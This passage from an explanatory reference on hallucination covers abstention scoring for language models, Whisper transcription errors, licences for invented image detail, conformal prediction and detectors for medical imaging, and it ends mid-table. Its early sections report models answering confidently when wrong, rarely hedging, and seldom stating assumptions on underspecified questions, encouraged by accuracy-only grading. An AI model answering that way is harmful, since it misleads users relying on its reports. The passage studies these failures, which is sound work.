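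Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.)

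| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The top row shows ordinary grading, under which answering is always better than abstaining. A clinic would set t at 0.99 if it considered the harm of a wrong dosage to be 99 times the benefit of a right one.

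The rule only works if the model's confidence is accurate. *CalibraRL* (2026) found that more confident answers tended to be right more often, but that confidence was generally too high. Many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.75 would have let them through.

Training a model to follow the rule is also difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that training with one fixed penalty teaches a model a single level of risk tolerance, although a quiz and a prescription call for different levels. An earlier method stated the confidence target in the prompt, but its developers reported that the model did not learn to change its behavior when the target changed. The 2026 method trains a model to choose between answering and abstaining according to the stated target.

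In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of their argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede that real users rarely state a threshold. A model then has to judge the stakes itself, and a wrong elevator capacity matters more than a wrong acronym. The rule also doesn't account for partly right answers or hedges such as "I would guess". It doesn't apply to fiction, since a story has no correct answer to grade.

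### How models did in 2026

The *Nature* paper shows that grading only by the share of correct answers can hide large differences in error rates. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of them. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 1 point, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than o4-mini (21.8% against 20.2%).

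In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues also tested four leading models with a simple safeguard. Each model answered every question twice, then compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores, to within about a percentage point:

| | Correct, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
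|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but every model also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score, even with no penalty for errors. With no penalty, however, the researchers tested a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had never answered, even though the instructions stated the penalty.

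These questions all had a definite answer, but many real requests don't because the user has left something out. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) included questions that lacked a necessary detail, such as which person or place they referred to. Models attempted 471 answers to such questions, and 52.0% were wrong. Models named an assumption or pointed out the missing context first in only 27 of the 471, although under OpenAI's guidelines a model should consider stating assumptions and asking for clarification.

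The wording of an answer also did not reliably show whether it was a guess. Across all questions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "probably". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but a reader who trusted only the unhedged answers would still often have been misled.

### Invented phrases in transcripts

A speech recogniser works from a recording, but it can still add words that nobody spoke. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio. Like a chatbot, Whisper predicts each word partly from the words before it, so it can produce a fluent sentence even when the audio contains little clear speech.

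The best-known study of this problem is by Koenecke and colleagues (2024). According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), they used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for studying aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied a false authority. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) adds that the rate was higher in recordings with long pauses, which are common in aphasia.

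Later researchers have mostly tested transcription models on recordings without speech. The correct transcript is empty, so any text is invented and a computer can count the errors.

| System | Non-speech recordings that produced text |
|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3, in a 2025 study | 40.3% |
| Whisper large-v3, in a 2026 study | 86.9% |
| The same, after a correction to its internal signals | 27.3% |
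| Four other recognisers, in a 2026 study | 25.2% to 35.5% |
| A system designed to detect uncertain sound, in the same study | 4.5% |

The first figure comes from *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts*, which cites earlier work for it. The next two come from *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), and the last two from *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026). The two results for unmodified Whisper differ by a factor of two, so the choice of recordings and settings probably matters a great deal, and only figures from the same study are comparable. Aparin and colleagues found that their correction made transcripts of real speech slightly less accurate.

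None of these figures replaces the 1% from 2024. A recogniser that fills 40% of silent clips with text may rarely add anything to a clear conversation, and one that produces no text from noise may still insert a phrase between two real sentences. Both kinds of error matter in a medical consultation, where a doctor may pause to examine the patient or type. Software that turns the transcript into a clinical note can also invent details, such as a dose that the doctor never mentioned.

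*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) lists the phrases that Whisper most often invents, so that software could find and delete them. Many of Whisper's inventions are stock phrases, such as acknowledgments and text typical of subtitles. But people also say such things, so a filter that checks only the transcript could delete real speech.

*Calm-Whisper* (2025) reduced inventions on non-speech audio by over 80%. Its claim that reviewers can recognise and remove most inventions in real speech seems optimistic for anyone who has only the transcript, because a sentence about a new medicine looks the same whether or not the patient said it.

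### Blanks, vague answers and sources to check

A language model can leave out uncertain details, which most image programs cannot do because every pixel must have some value. A sentence can omit a date, and a transcript can include "[inaudible]". Text can also be vague without being false. "Sometime in autumn" is a natural answer to a question about a birthday and may be true, whereas averaging possible images produces blur. Text can therefore be both realistic and accurate more easily than images can, provided that the reader will accept a less specific answer.

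However, the result is often harder to check. An MRI program can test whether its image is consistent with the scanner's measurements, but a question about a stranger's birthday contains no information about the date, so every date fits it equally well. Checking the answer requires another source.

Summaries, translations and transcripts are different because they can be checked against a source. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must add facts to a summary, since software that can compare each statement with the original text can discard the unsupported ones. For a transcript, if a voice detector finds no voice in a ten-second stretch of audio, that is good evidence against any sentence placed there. The detector can't determine whether a mumbled word was "fifteen" or "fifty", and a listener may not be able to either. As with the Xerox scans, even the easy checks are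 possible only if someone kept the original.

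## Specifying what a model may invent

A licence to invent states which details a model may add without evidence in a given use, and which it may not. Developers can use one in place of an instruction such as "do not hallucinate", which they cannot build to. A model that writes stories has to make things up, and an MRI program has to fill in detail that the scan did not measure (the null space), where healthy tissue is as much a guess as a tumour.

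### The parts of a licence

The form below is a construction of this reference, not a published standard, and the entries are examples.

| | Diagnostic brain MRI | Phone photo at high zoom | Scanned invoice | Short story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people take the output to assert | This patient's anatomy | Roughly how the scene looked | The characters on the page | Nothing about the real world |
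| Who relies on it, and for what | Doctors, to find and treat disease | The photographer, as a memento | Accountants and auditors, to pay and check | Readers, for pleasure |
| Protected content | Lesions, bleeding, vessels | Faces, signs, number plates | Digits, names, dates | Real people, facts the author wants kept |
| Evidence a protected detail needs | A probability above a set threshold, given the scan data | Visible in the merged frames | Legible in the scan | A source |
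| Permitted fill | Fine texture without diagnostic meaning | Leaves, brick, fur | Clean paper, smooth edges on letters | Characters, plot, dialogue |
| If evidence is short | Mark as uncertain or scan further | Leave blurred | Leave blank or rescan | Ask the author |
| Disclosure | Method and acceleration, with marks on doubtful areas | Label in the file | Marks on doubtful characters | A label of "fiction" |
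| Test | Known lesions added and removed, then read by radiologists | Known faces and signs at a distance | Comparison with the paper | Check of real names and facts |

A licence to invent detail covers only the use it was given for. If the phone's owner gives the photograph to the police, they may rely on it to read a number plate, which the licence for mementos doesn't cover.

Protected content has to cover real details that a program might erase as well as false ones it might add.

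The evidence rule must also cover clues from elsewhere in the data. Suppose an invoice lists two amounts, 40 and a partly smudged "?5", and a total of 125. If the total is correct, the smudged amount is 85, but the supplier may have added wrongly, and an auditor would want to know. The software should leave the digit blank and offer 85 only as a marked suggestion.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, trained a model to follow a similar rule when reading damaged identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. They rewarded it for copying clear characters, flagging blurred ones that a person could still recognise, and leaving a space for unreadable ones. If a blot covers the "ti" in "Beautiful", the model should leave a gap, even though anyone could guess the word. On a test with simulated damage, the model's hallucination-free accuracy was about 28 percentage points higher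 than that of OpenAI's older GPT-4o.

A scanner can also respond to weak evidence by collecting more. *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (2024) proposes scanning in rounds. After each round, software estimates a range for the quantity the doctor needs, and the scan stops once that range is narrow enough. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) extends this to several conditions at once. Its knee-scan simulations started at 16-fold acceleration and added data until the ranges for up to five conditions were all narrower than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking more conditions required more data on average.

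The first method's guarantee held for each round separately but not for whichever round the scan stopped at, and the later method also fixed this flaw. But the limit of 0.1 was only for demonstration, and the ranges predict what a classifier would output for the complete scan. The classifier may be wrong about whether the patient has the condition.

### Generating CT from PET

Positron emission tomography (PET) shows where a radioactive tracer collects in the body, while CT shows how strongly tissue weakens X-rays. Granstedt and colleagues argue that the physics of the two scans differs so much that PET data cannot determine a unique CT image. They expect a model that generates CT images from PET data to hallucinate, and call this use of generative models "not advisable".

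Some researchers do it anyway, for a narrower purpose. The body absorbs part of the tracer's radiation, and scanners usually correct for this with a CT scan. *Beyond CT* describes networks that instead predict a synthetic CT from the uncorrected PET image. In *Total-body [18F]FDG-PET/CT imaging of healthy volunteers with minimal effective dose*, researchers scanned 47 volunteers using a synthetic CT and less tracer. The radiation dose fell from 2.8 to about 0.45 millisieverts, and PET measurements for whole organs stayed comparable.

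Nobody has to read anatomy from a synthetic CT of this kind, so an invented detail matters only if it distorts the PET values. The FDA staff's advice seems right for a CT image that a doctor will examine, but too broad for one that only corrects another scan. Even for correction, averages over healthy organs can't show whether the PET value of a small tumour would be accurate.

*UniPET*, which describes a model that generates PET images from CT, rules out using the images for definitive cancer staging or for assessing response to treatment, but suggests they might help with triage after further clinical trials. Even in triage, a synthetic image may omit disease that leaves no trace on CT, and the patient could then wait longer for a real PET scan.

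### When to show a doubtful lesion

Evidence for a lesion is often partial, so a licence needs a threshold. Let p be the probability of a lesion given the data, a the harm of showing a false lesion and m the harm of missing a real one. If correct images do no harm, showing the lesion has an expected harm of (1 − p)a, and leaving it out has an expected harm of pm. Showing it is better when

pm > (1 − p)a, which means p > a/(a + m)

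Suppose the probability that a lesion is present is 10%. If missing a lesion is 4 times as harmful as showing a false one, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%, and the program should leave the lesion out. If missing it is 19 times as harmful, the threshold is 5% and the program should show it.

Doctors may find it hard to put numbers on a and m, but they can often say at what risk they would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

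Applied literally, the 5% threshold would put a lesion into the scans of all 1,000 patients in the earlier example, although 900 of them don't have one. It would be better to leave the image alone and mark the area as uncertain. Suppose a mark costs u = 0.2 units, for the reader's time and any further scan, whether or not the lesion is real. With a = 1, the total harm for the 1,000 patients is:

| | Show a lesion in everyone | Show no lesions | Mark everyone as uncertain |
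|---|---|---|---|
| Missed lesion costs 4 | 900 | 400 | 200 |
| Missed lesion costs 19 | 900 | 1,900 | 200 |

In general, a mark does the least harm when

u/m < p < 1 − u/a

With these numbers, the program should mark lesions with probabilities between 5% and 80% if the penalty for a miss is 4, and between about 1% and 80% if it is 19. Marking never helps if u is at least am/(a + m), which is 0.8 units in the first case and 0.95 in the second. The penalty for a mark may also grow with the number of marks, because readers who see too many may start to ignore them.

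When both errors are equally harmful, this becomes Chow's rule, a classic result about when a classifier should decline to answer. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule requires exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and that how harmful each error is is usually unknown too. A hospital should therefore check whether its decision would change under other plausible values.

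The confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed for language models follow the same reasoning, with "I don't know" in place of the mark. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* explains why an earlier attempt to train a model to follow such thresholds failed. The training method compared several answers to the same question and rescaled their scores to a standard spread. Suppose half the answers are wrong and half are "I don't know". A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%, but after rescaling its score is −1 in both cases. The model therefore had almost no way to learn that errors matter more at the higher threshold.

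The newer method drops the rescaling and keeps the largest penalties from dominating training. As the user's stated accuracy target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions that a small model trained this way declined rose from about 19% to 49%. Its average accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

### Adjusting realism at run time

Some image models let the user choose between accuracy and realism each time they run. Zilberstein and colleagues, whose adjustable network appeared earlier, use a model that turns noise into an image along a curved path. The network learns the average direction of travel between any two points on the path, s and t. The noise in the input fixes s, and the user chooses t. The output is

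x + (1 − s) · v(x, s, t)

where x is the noisy input and v is the average direction. If t equals s, the network continues in a straight line in its current direction and arrives at the posterior mean. If t is 1, it takes account of the whole remaining curve and arrives at a realistic image.

In the earlier example with one unknown number and a reading of 2, the middle setting gives 1.24, between the posterior mean of 1 and the realistic answer of 1.41. Its mean squared error is only 0.53, compared with 0.50 for the posterior mean. According to *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model* (2025), changing the balance before such methods existed could mean retraining or redesigning the network.

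In tasks other than removing noise, the setting also affects how well the output fits the data. When Zilberstein and colleagues filled in a missing square of a picture, the results did not change steadily in one direction near the realistic end of the setting's range.

The setting alone can't enforce a licence for what the model may invent, because it applies to the whole image. It can't keep a face accurate while making the grass behind it realistic. Even at the accurate end, averaging can fade a faint lesion.

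### Enforcing data consistency

A developer can also force an image to match the measurements. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Measured-Subspace Consistency*, found that some diffusion programs for MRI gave different values on different runs even for k-space lines that the scanner had recorded. They add one final step to any such program:

z′ = z + A⁺(y − Az)

Here z is the program's image, y is the recorded data and A⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which converts a mismatch in the data into a change to the image. The step corrects the measured part and leaves the null-space part unchanged. In practice, Lee and Choi replace the program's version of the recorded lines with the recorded data and recombine the coils, which leaves a small mismatch. For one common program, this reduced the mismatch on recorded lines by a median factor of 16.5 across five types of brain image, without retraining.

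Matching noisy data exactly reproduces the noise in the image, so *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Approximate Posterior Sampling for Sparse-View and Limited-Angle CT* (2026) uses a softer correction. Granstedt and colleagues note that softer constraints allow a network to remove noise, but they say it is unknown whether the trade-off is worthwhile in many medical uses.

Dropping the constraint altogether can do visible damage. *FORCE-Interior* (2026) reports that, in a test on 20 low-dose CT slices with marked lesions, errors in the lesions' brightness and contrast rose substantially when the researchers removed the repeated comparison with the data.

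Programs also differ in how strictly they enforce consistency with the measurements. *DM4CT* (2026) compares four methods on an industrial CT scan from 80 angles. The method that repeatedly optimised the fit drew the least image content from the null space, which the measurements cannot determine. A method with a single corrective step drew more than a method that only nudged the image towards the data. A licence should therefore state the largest permitted mismatch with the measurements, rather than only require "data consistency".

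### Training for the task

If a licence protects lesions or digits, developers can include them in the training objective. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, extended Blau and Michaeli's tradeoff by adding a classifier that sorts restored images into two classes, such as "lesion" and "healthy". They define

C(D, P) = min ε(X̂ | c₀) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

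where ε is the error rate of a fixed classifier c₀ on the restored images X̂. D and P limit distortion and the departure from realism, as before. Liu and colleagues prove that the lowest error rate either falls or stays level as these limits loosen.

They conclude that a program cannot always minimise distortion, unrealism and classification errors together. But their theorem doesn't prove that more realism always makes classification worse, because it would also hold if the classification error stayed the same. *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2026) cites later work on compression that found no inherent conflict between realism and classification.

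The earlier patients illustrate both possibilities. Suppose a classifier reports a lesion exactly when the image shows one. For the 1,000 patients with a 10% probability of a lesion, perfect realism raises the lowest possible error rate from 10% to 18%. If we also include the second group, which has a higher probability of a lesion, perfect realism across all outputs no longer raises the error rate.

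Liu and colleagues also prove that restoration can't lower the best possible error rate. If the best decision from the raw measurements is wrong 10% of the time, no decision from a restored image can be wrong less often. They therefore recommend classifying the degraded data directly when the type of degradation is known. A radiologist can't read raw MRI data (k-space), however, so a better reconstruction can help a person use information that was already in the data.

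When the degradation is unknown, Liu and colleagues recommend training the restoration program partly on classification errors. For lesions, a developer could minimise

squared error + w · (a · false lesions + m · missed lesions)

where w sets the weight of the task, and a and m are the costs from the decision rule. This protects only the findings on the list. Granstedt and colleagues warn that doctors may use one image for several tasks, and that improving it for one can make it worse for another.

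*Text-Aware Image Restoration with Diffusion Models* (2025) applies this approach to text in images. Its program, TeReDiff, trains an image restorer together with a module that finds and reads text. TeReDiff made more text readable than several other restorers did, but a later comparison showed that many of the words were wrong.

### Protecting regions of an image

A program can also treat protected regions differently from the rest of the image. *TGSR* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a Samsung research centre, adds a detector that looks for false text while a diffusion model sharpens a photograph. Where the detector finds any, the program steers that region towards a plainer enlargement made without a generative model, and it sharpens the rest of the picture as usual.

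The researchers tested it on 847 pairs of real photographs, using a separate program to read the text in each result:

| | Share of recognised text that was correct | Share of the real text recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Bicubic enlargement | 68.8% | 22.1% |
| TeReDiff | 53.2% | 42.4% |
| TeReDiff, with all text made plainer | 65.6% | 37.8% |
| TeReDiff with TGSR | 70.9% | 42.2% |

TeReDiff recovered almost twice as much text as bicubic enlargement, but nearly half of what the reading program recognised was wrong. TGSR removed many of these errors and lost almost no correct text. For the smallest quarter of the text, the correct share rose from 15.0% to 36.5%, so most of it was still wrong. Some errors may come from the reading program rather than the restored images.

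In tests of the detector alone, 60% to 65% of the regions it flagged contained false text. Hu and colleagues set it to avoid false alarms, which blur readable text, and accepted more misses, which leave false text in place. That setting is reasonable for a holiday photograph. On an invoice, a wrong amount is worse than a blurred one, so the cost rule calls for flagging text at a lower probability of being false. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the method to faces and number plates but did not test this.

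### How strict a diagnostic licence should be

One possible rule allows no unsupported detail in a diagnostic image. Germany took a similar approach when it banned pattern matching in legally significant scans. A document scanner can comply, but a fast MRI scan leaves gaps in the data that must be filled, and even filling them with zeros affects the image. A strict rule is workable if it forbids showing either a protected finding or healthy tissue as certain when only the prior supports it.

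Granstedt and colleagues accept that an imperfect model can be useful, especially if it improves on existing care. This supports allowing a prior when it helps readers find disease, but the benefit may depend on who reads the images. In the stroke study described earlier, a denoising network helped residents but made experienced neuroradiologists less accurate. *From task-specific AI to multimodal foundation models in PET/CT* reports that prospective reader studies in PET are much rarer than technical tests on old scans. Reader studies can also be too small to catch rare errors.

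Zilberstein and colleagues hold that the balance between accuracy and realism depends on the user. For photographs, that is a good reason to provide a slider, but in a hospital the technician who sets it may not be the doctor who relies on the image.

For diagnosis, a licence should therefore allow a prior only if reader studies show that the intended readers find the protected conditions at least as well with it as without it. Radiologists could still adjust the texture to their taste, within the limits those studies covered.

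## Estimating where a model is guessing

A licence can require software to mark doubtful details, but the software has to find them without having the true image to compare against. The most direct approach is to run a generative model many times on the same measurements and see where its outputs differ.

### Mapping disagreement between samples

For a model that can draw posterior samples, the procedure is:

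1. Draw many samples from the same measurements, for example 64.
2. For each pixel, calculate the standard deviation across the samples.
3. Display the standard deviations as a map, in which bright areas mark disagreement.

In the two-pixel example, 60% of the samples are (9, 1) and 40% are (2, 8). Each pixel has a standard deviation of 3.4, so the map marks both as uncertain. A map can also reveal details missing from the displayed image. If some samples contain a lesion, the map marks the area even when the displayed image shows healthy tissue there.

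Finding rare details takes many samples. If a lesion has a posterior probability of 10%, there is a 19% chance that none of 16 samples will show it, but only a 0.1% chance with 64. In tests reported in *CHEM*, a common diffusion method took 82 seconds per image, so drawing 64 samples one after another would take nearly an hour and a half.

The map is reliable only if the model's prior is. Suppose every training image with a sum of 10 was (9, 1), but the true image is (2, 8). All 64 samples then show (9, 1), and the map is completely dark. Every sample also fits the measurements, so a data-consistency check does not detect the error. Iagaru and colleagues warn that low disagreement between samples can make a hallucination look like a high-confidence detail.

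The theorem that a single realistic, data-consistent answer must sometimes be false also applies to multiple samples of this kind if they lie closer together than half the diameter of the feasible set. In the two-pixel example that limit is 4.95, so the theorem applies to identical samples, which are 0 apart. Agreement between samples is therefore reassuring only if few realistic images fit the data.

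Comparing several separately trained networks does not reliably show where they are guessing, because networks trained on the same images share the same gaps. Gätzner and Kirschner (2026), in *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography*, combined ten networks that differed only in their random starting values. In one set of simulated CT scans, the ranges based on the networks' disagreement were narrower than those from any other method compared, and they contained the true pixel values least often.

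Researchers can check a sampler by comparing its stated probabilities with the outcomes of many experiments. A 90% range should contain the true value about 90% of the time. In *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?*, Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024) found broad agreement in a few cases but concluded that existing methods generally do not quantify uncertainty reliably.

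### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a range from the errors a model made on cases with known answers, so it works even if the prior is wrong. Suppose a hospital wants a 90% range for the brightness of a patch of liver in a reconstructed CT image:

1. Collect 99 calibration images for which the truth is known and which the developers did not use for training.
2. Run the model on each one and record its error in the patch.
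3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, say 12 HU.
4. For a new patient, report the model's answer plus or minus 12 HU.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking among the lowest 90, which would make it no larger than 12 HU. For n calibration images and a permitted miss rate of α, the bound is the calibration error with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

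The 90% is an average over patients and over possible calibration sets. The share of future patients that a particular range covers typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration images, and by about 1 point with 999.

The guarantee doesn't apply to individual patients or lesions. Suppose 5% of patients have a lesion that the measurements do not capture, and the program always shows healthy tissue. A lesion scores 1 and healthy tissue scores 0. About five of the 99 calibration errors are then 1 and the rest are 0, so the 90th smallest is 0 and the resulting range has no width. The range misses every lesion but still exceeds the target, because it is right for the other 95% of patients.

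The hospital could calibrate on 99 patients who have such lesions. All the errors would then be 1, and every patient's range would include both a lesion and healthy tissue. These ranges would be correct, but they wouldn't help a doctor decide which patients to investigate.

A new scanner can also invalidate the guarantee, because its images come from a different population than the calibration images. If the errors follow a bell curve and the new scanner doubles their size, coverage falls from 90% to 59%. The hospital can't detect this drop from the procedure unless it collects new cases with known answers.

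Coverage can also be an average over pixels. In a 512-by-512 image, 90% coverage leaves about 26,000 pixels outside their ranges. The ranges could miss an entire lesion of 5 by 5 pixels, and coverage would fall by less than 0.01 percentage points. Calibrating on the largest error in each image avoids this, since all the pixels are then within range in 90% of images. But the ranges may become so wide that they fit both a lesion and healthy tissue almost everywhere.

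Developers can narrow the ranges where the model is usually accurate by multiplying a disagreement map by a calibrated factor. If the 90th smallest ratio of error to disagreement is 2.5, each pixel's range is 2.5 times its standard deviation. However, where all the samples agree on a false detail, the standard deviation and the range are both 0. The factor will not reflect this problem if it occurs in fewer than one in ten calibration cases.

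Separate ranges for each pixel also don't show how pixels vary together. In the two-pixel example, ranges of 2 to 9 for the left pixel and 1 to 8 for the right would allow (9, 8), although the instrument measured a sum of 10. Cohen and colleagues describe a method that accounts for these relationships. Here it could set one range along the line from (9, 1) to (2, 8).

### Ranges for patterns instead of pixels

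In December 2025, *CHEM* introduced the Conformal Hallucination Estimation Metric, which applies conformal ranges to patterns in an image. The metric breaks the image into wavelets, small wave-like patterns that each have a size, direction and position. It can also use shearlets, which suit edges because they include long, thin patterns at many angles.

For two pixels, the simplest wavelet records half the difference between them, alongside their average. If the output is (9, 1) and the truth is (2, 8), both averages are 5, but the half-differences are 4 and −3. The whole error of 7 appears in one number. The metric then works as follows:

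1. Use calibration images to set a range around each pattern's strength in the output. The experiments used 99% ranges.
2. On test images with known answers, measure how far the true strength lies outside the range. With a range of plus or minus 2, the two-pixel error scores 7 − 2 = 5.
3. Cap each score so that one huge error can't dominate, and average the scores.

Patterns help because a false edge or blob strongly affects only a few wavelets, while noise spreads over many. If a false detail has a total size of 10 and affects 4 wavelets, at least one of them is off by 5 or more. If the same error were spread evenly over 100 wavelets, each would be off by only 1, which is within the range. The paper proves that the chance of missing a false detail falls exponentially as its largest wavelet error rises above the range.

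Step 2 requires the true image, so the metric can identify patterns that a model tends to get wrong, but a doctor cannot use it to check whether a particular edge in a new scan is false. The metric can also miss common errors. If a model makes the same large error in one pattern in 2% of the calibration images, the 99% range widens to include that error, and the error's score drops to zero.

The researchers tested three networks that sharpen blurred images of galaxies. A U-Net trained on squared error produced obvious false textures. Learnlets, a network with about 22,000 parameters compared with the U-Net's 7.8 million, had similar squared error but a much better hallucination score. After a certain point in training, the U-Net's training error kept falling while its hallucination score got worse. A developer who judged the U-Net only by its training error would have trained it for too long.

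The paper also explains mathematically why U-shaped networks hallucinate. It proves that no such network of limited size can be accurate on every possible image. It also derives an upper limit on the error, part of which comes from dividing a scene into pixels and can't be reduced by using a larger network. These results concern errors in general, and the proofs don't compare U-shaped networks with other designs. The proofs also assume that similar inputs have similar correct outputs, which the paper acknowledges is untrue of ill-posed inverse problems. The experiments are better evidence that design and training matter.

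On one galaxy image, the metric's maps concentrated on about 2% of the area, while a map of calibrated pixel ranges spread over 98%. The comparison favours the metric, because only the metric used the true image. Of the 1% of pixels that each map marked most strongly, only about 11% to 23% were the same, depending on the wavelet. This is far more than chance would produce, but too little for one map to replace the other.

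### Rejecting CT images that contradict the detector

Gätzner and Kirschner test a CT image against the scanner's raw data. From any proposed image, software can calculate the expected photon count for each ray and then the probability of the counts that the detector recorded. The test needs a threshold for how improbable is too improbable, which it sets during the scan:

1. Reconstruct an image from the first few angles.
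2. Use it to predict the counts at the next angle, and record the probability it gave to the counts that the detector then measured.
3. Add the new data, reconstruct again and repeat until the scan ends.
4. Multiply the recorded probabilities together, and reject any proposed image that gives the full data less than a twentieth of this product.

In logarithms, the test rejects an image x if

L(x) > β + log(1/δ)

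L(x) is the negative logarithm of the probability of the data if x were the true image. β is the same quantity computed from the running predictions, and δ is the permitted chance of ever rejecting the true image. For δ = 5%, log(1/δ) is about 3. The images that pass form the confidence set.

The proof divides the probability the predictions gave the measurements by the probability x gives them. If x is the true image, this ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, and its expected value stays at 1 however good or bad the predictions are. A gambler who starts with 1 coin and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 coins. The test rejects x only if the ratio reaches 20, so it has at most a 5% chance of rejecting the true image at any point in the scan.

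This guarantee applies to each patient separately, because the probability concerns only the noise in that patient's scan. It holds even if the reconstruction network has a bad prior, although poor predictions make the test more lenient. It assumes that the software models the scanner correctly and that the photon counts follow a Poisson distribution. Gätzner and Kirschner call for further validation before medical use.

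The simulated scans covered computer chips, fibre composites and lungs, with 100 test images of each and 10 rounds of noise. The test rejected the true image in fewer than 5% of cases, as the theorem requires. It usually rejected a copy of the true image rotated by 1 degree when the predictions came from a diffusion model and the dose was high, but it failed to reject copies rotated by more than 4 degrees when the predictions came from filtered back projection.

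The researchers then tested samples from diffusion models. Those that passed were considerably more accurate on average than those that failed. However, the researchers defined a hallucination as any sample that failed the test, so the experiment doesn't show what share of false details the test catches.

That share could be low for small details. At the highest dose, β exceeded the true image's L by about 44,000 on average for the computer chips, even with the diffusion model. A false detail passes unless it worsens the fit by more than that. Each detector channel received at most 41,000 photons per angle. Roughly calculated, a false detail one channel wide that blocked an extra tenth of the beam at all 190 angles would worsen the fit by at most about 42,000, so it would typically pass. A detail in the null space always passes.

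The test accepts or rejects an image as a whole. To map the uncertainty within an image, Gätzner and Kirschner push several copies of it as far apart as they can while keeping them all in the confidence set, then record the range of values at each pixel. These ranges contained nearly all the true pixel values but were wide. Using a diffusion model to keep the copies realistic made the ranges much narrower, but also made them depend on the model's prior again.

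### Checking virtual stains

Pathologists usually stain tissue with chemicals before they examine it under a microscope. Virtual staining replaces the chemicals with a network that turns an image of the unstained tissue's natural glow into a picture of stained tissue. The network can add or omit cells, and pathologists have no chemically stained image to compare with its output.

*A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a detector called AQuA. One network generates a stained image from an image of unstained tissue. A second network converts the result back into an unstained image, and the first network stains it again. Repeating this cycle several times amplifies small inconsistencies. A group of classifiers then uses the whole sequence to vote on whether to accept the first stained image.

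The researchers trained the classifiers with pictures from well-trained staining networks as good examples and pictures from networks they had stopped training early as bad ones. AQuA sorted about 2,100 kidney pictures with 99.8% accuracy and about 2,400 lung pictures with 97.8% accuracy. It also rejected pictures from a network that had failed in another way, by memorising a small training set.

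Some of the errors AQuA caught could have affected treatment. In a case of lung transplant rejection, one poor network left out many immune cells, which could have led a pathologist to conclude that the body was not rejecting the lung. Three pathologists rated some of the poor networks' pictures as acceptable, while AQuA rejected all of them. Huang and colleagues call this superhuman, but the comparison was uneven because the pathologists rated staining quality, whereas the researchers graded AQuA on whether it recognised pictures from poor networks.

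The labels also limit what AQuA can detect. If a well-trained network invents a single cell, the picture is still labeled good, so high accuracy doesn't show that AQuA would detect the cell. AQuA also accepted a picture filled with red blood cells that the pathologists had rejected, probably because its training data contained few similar pictures. The test pictures came from only three kidney patients and one lung patient. UCLA Samueli's *AI Watching AI* discloses that three of the researchers are listed as inventors on a patent application for the technology.

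### Choosing and combining methods

| Method | What it needs | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
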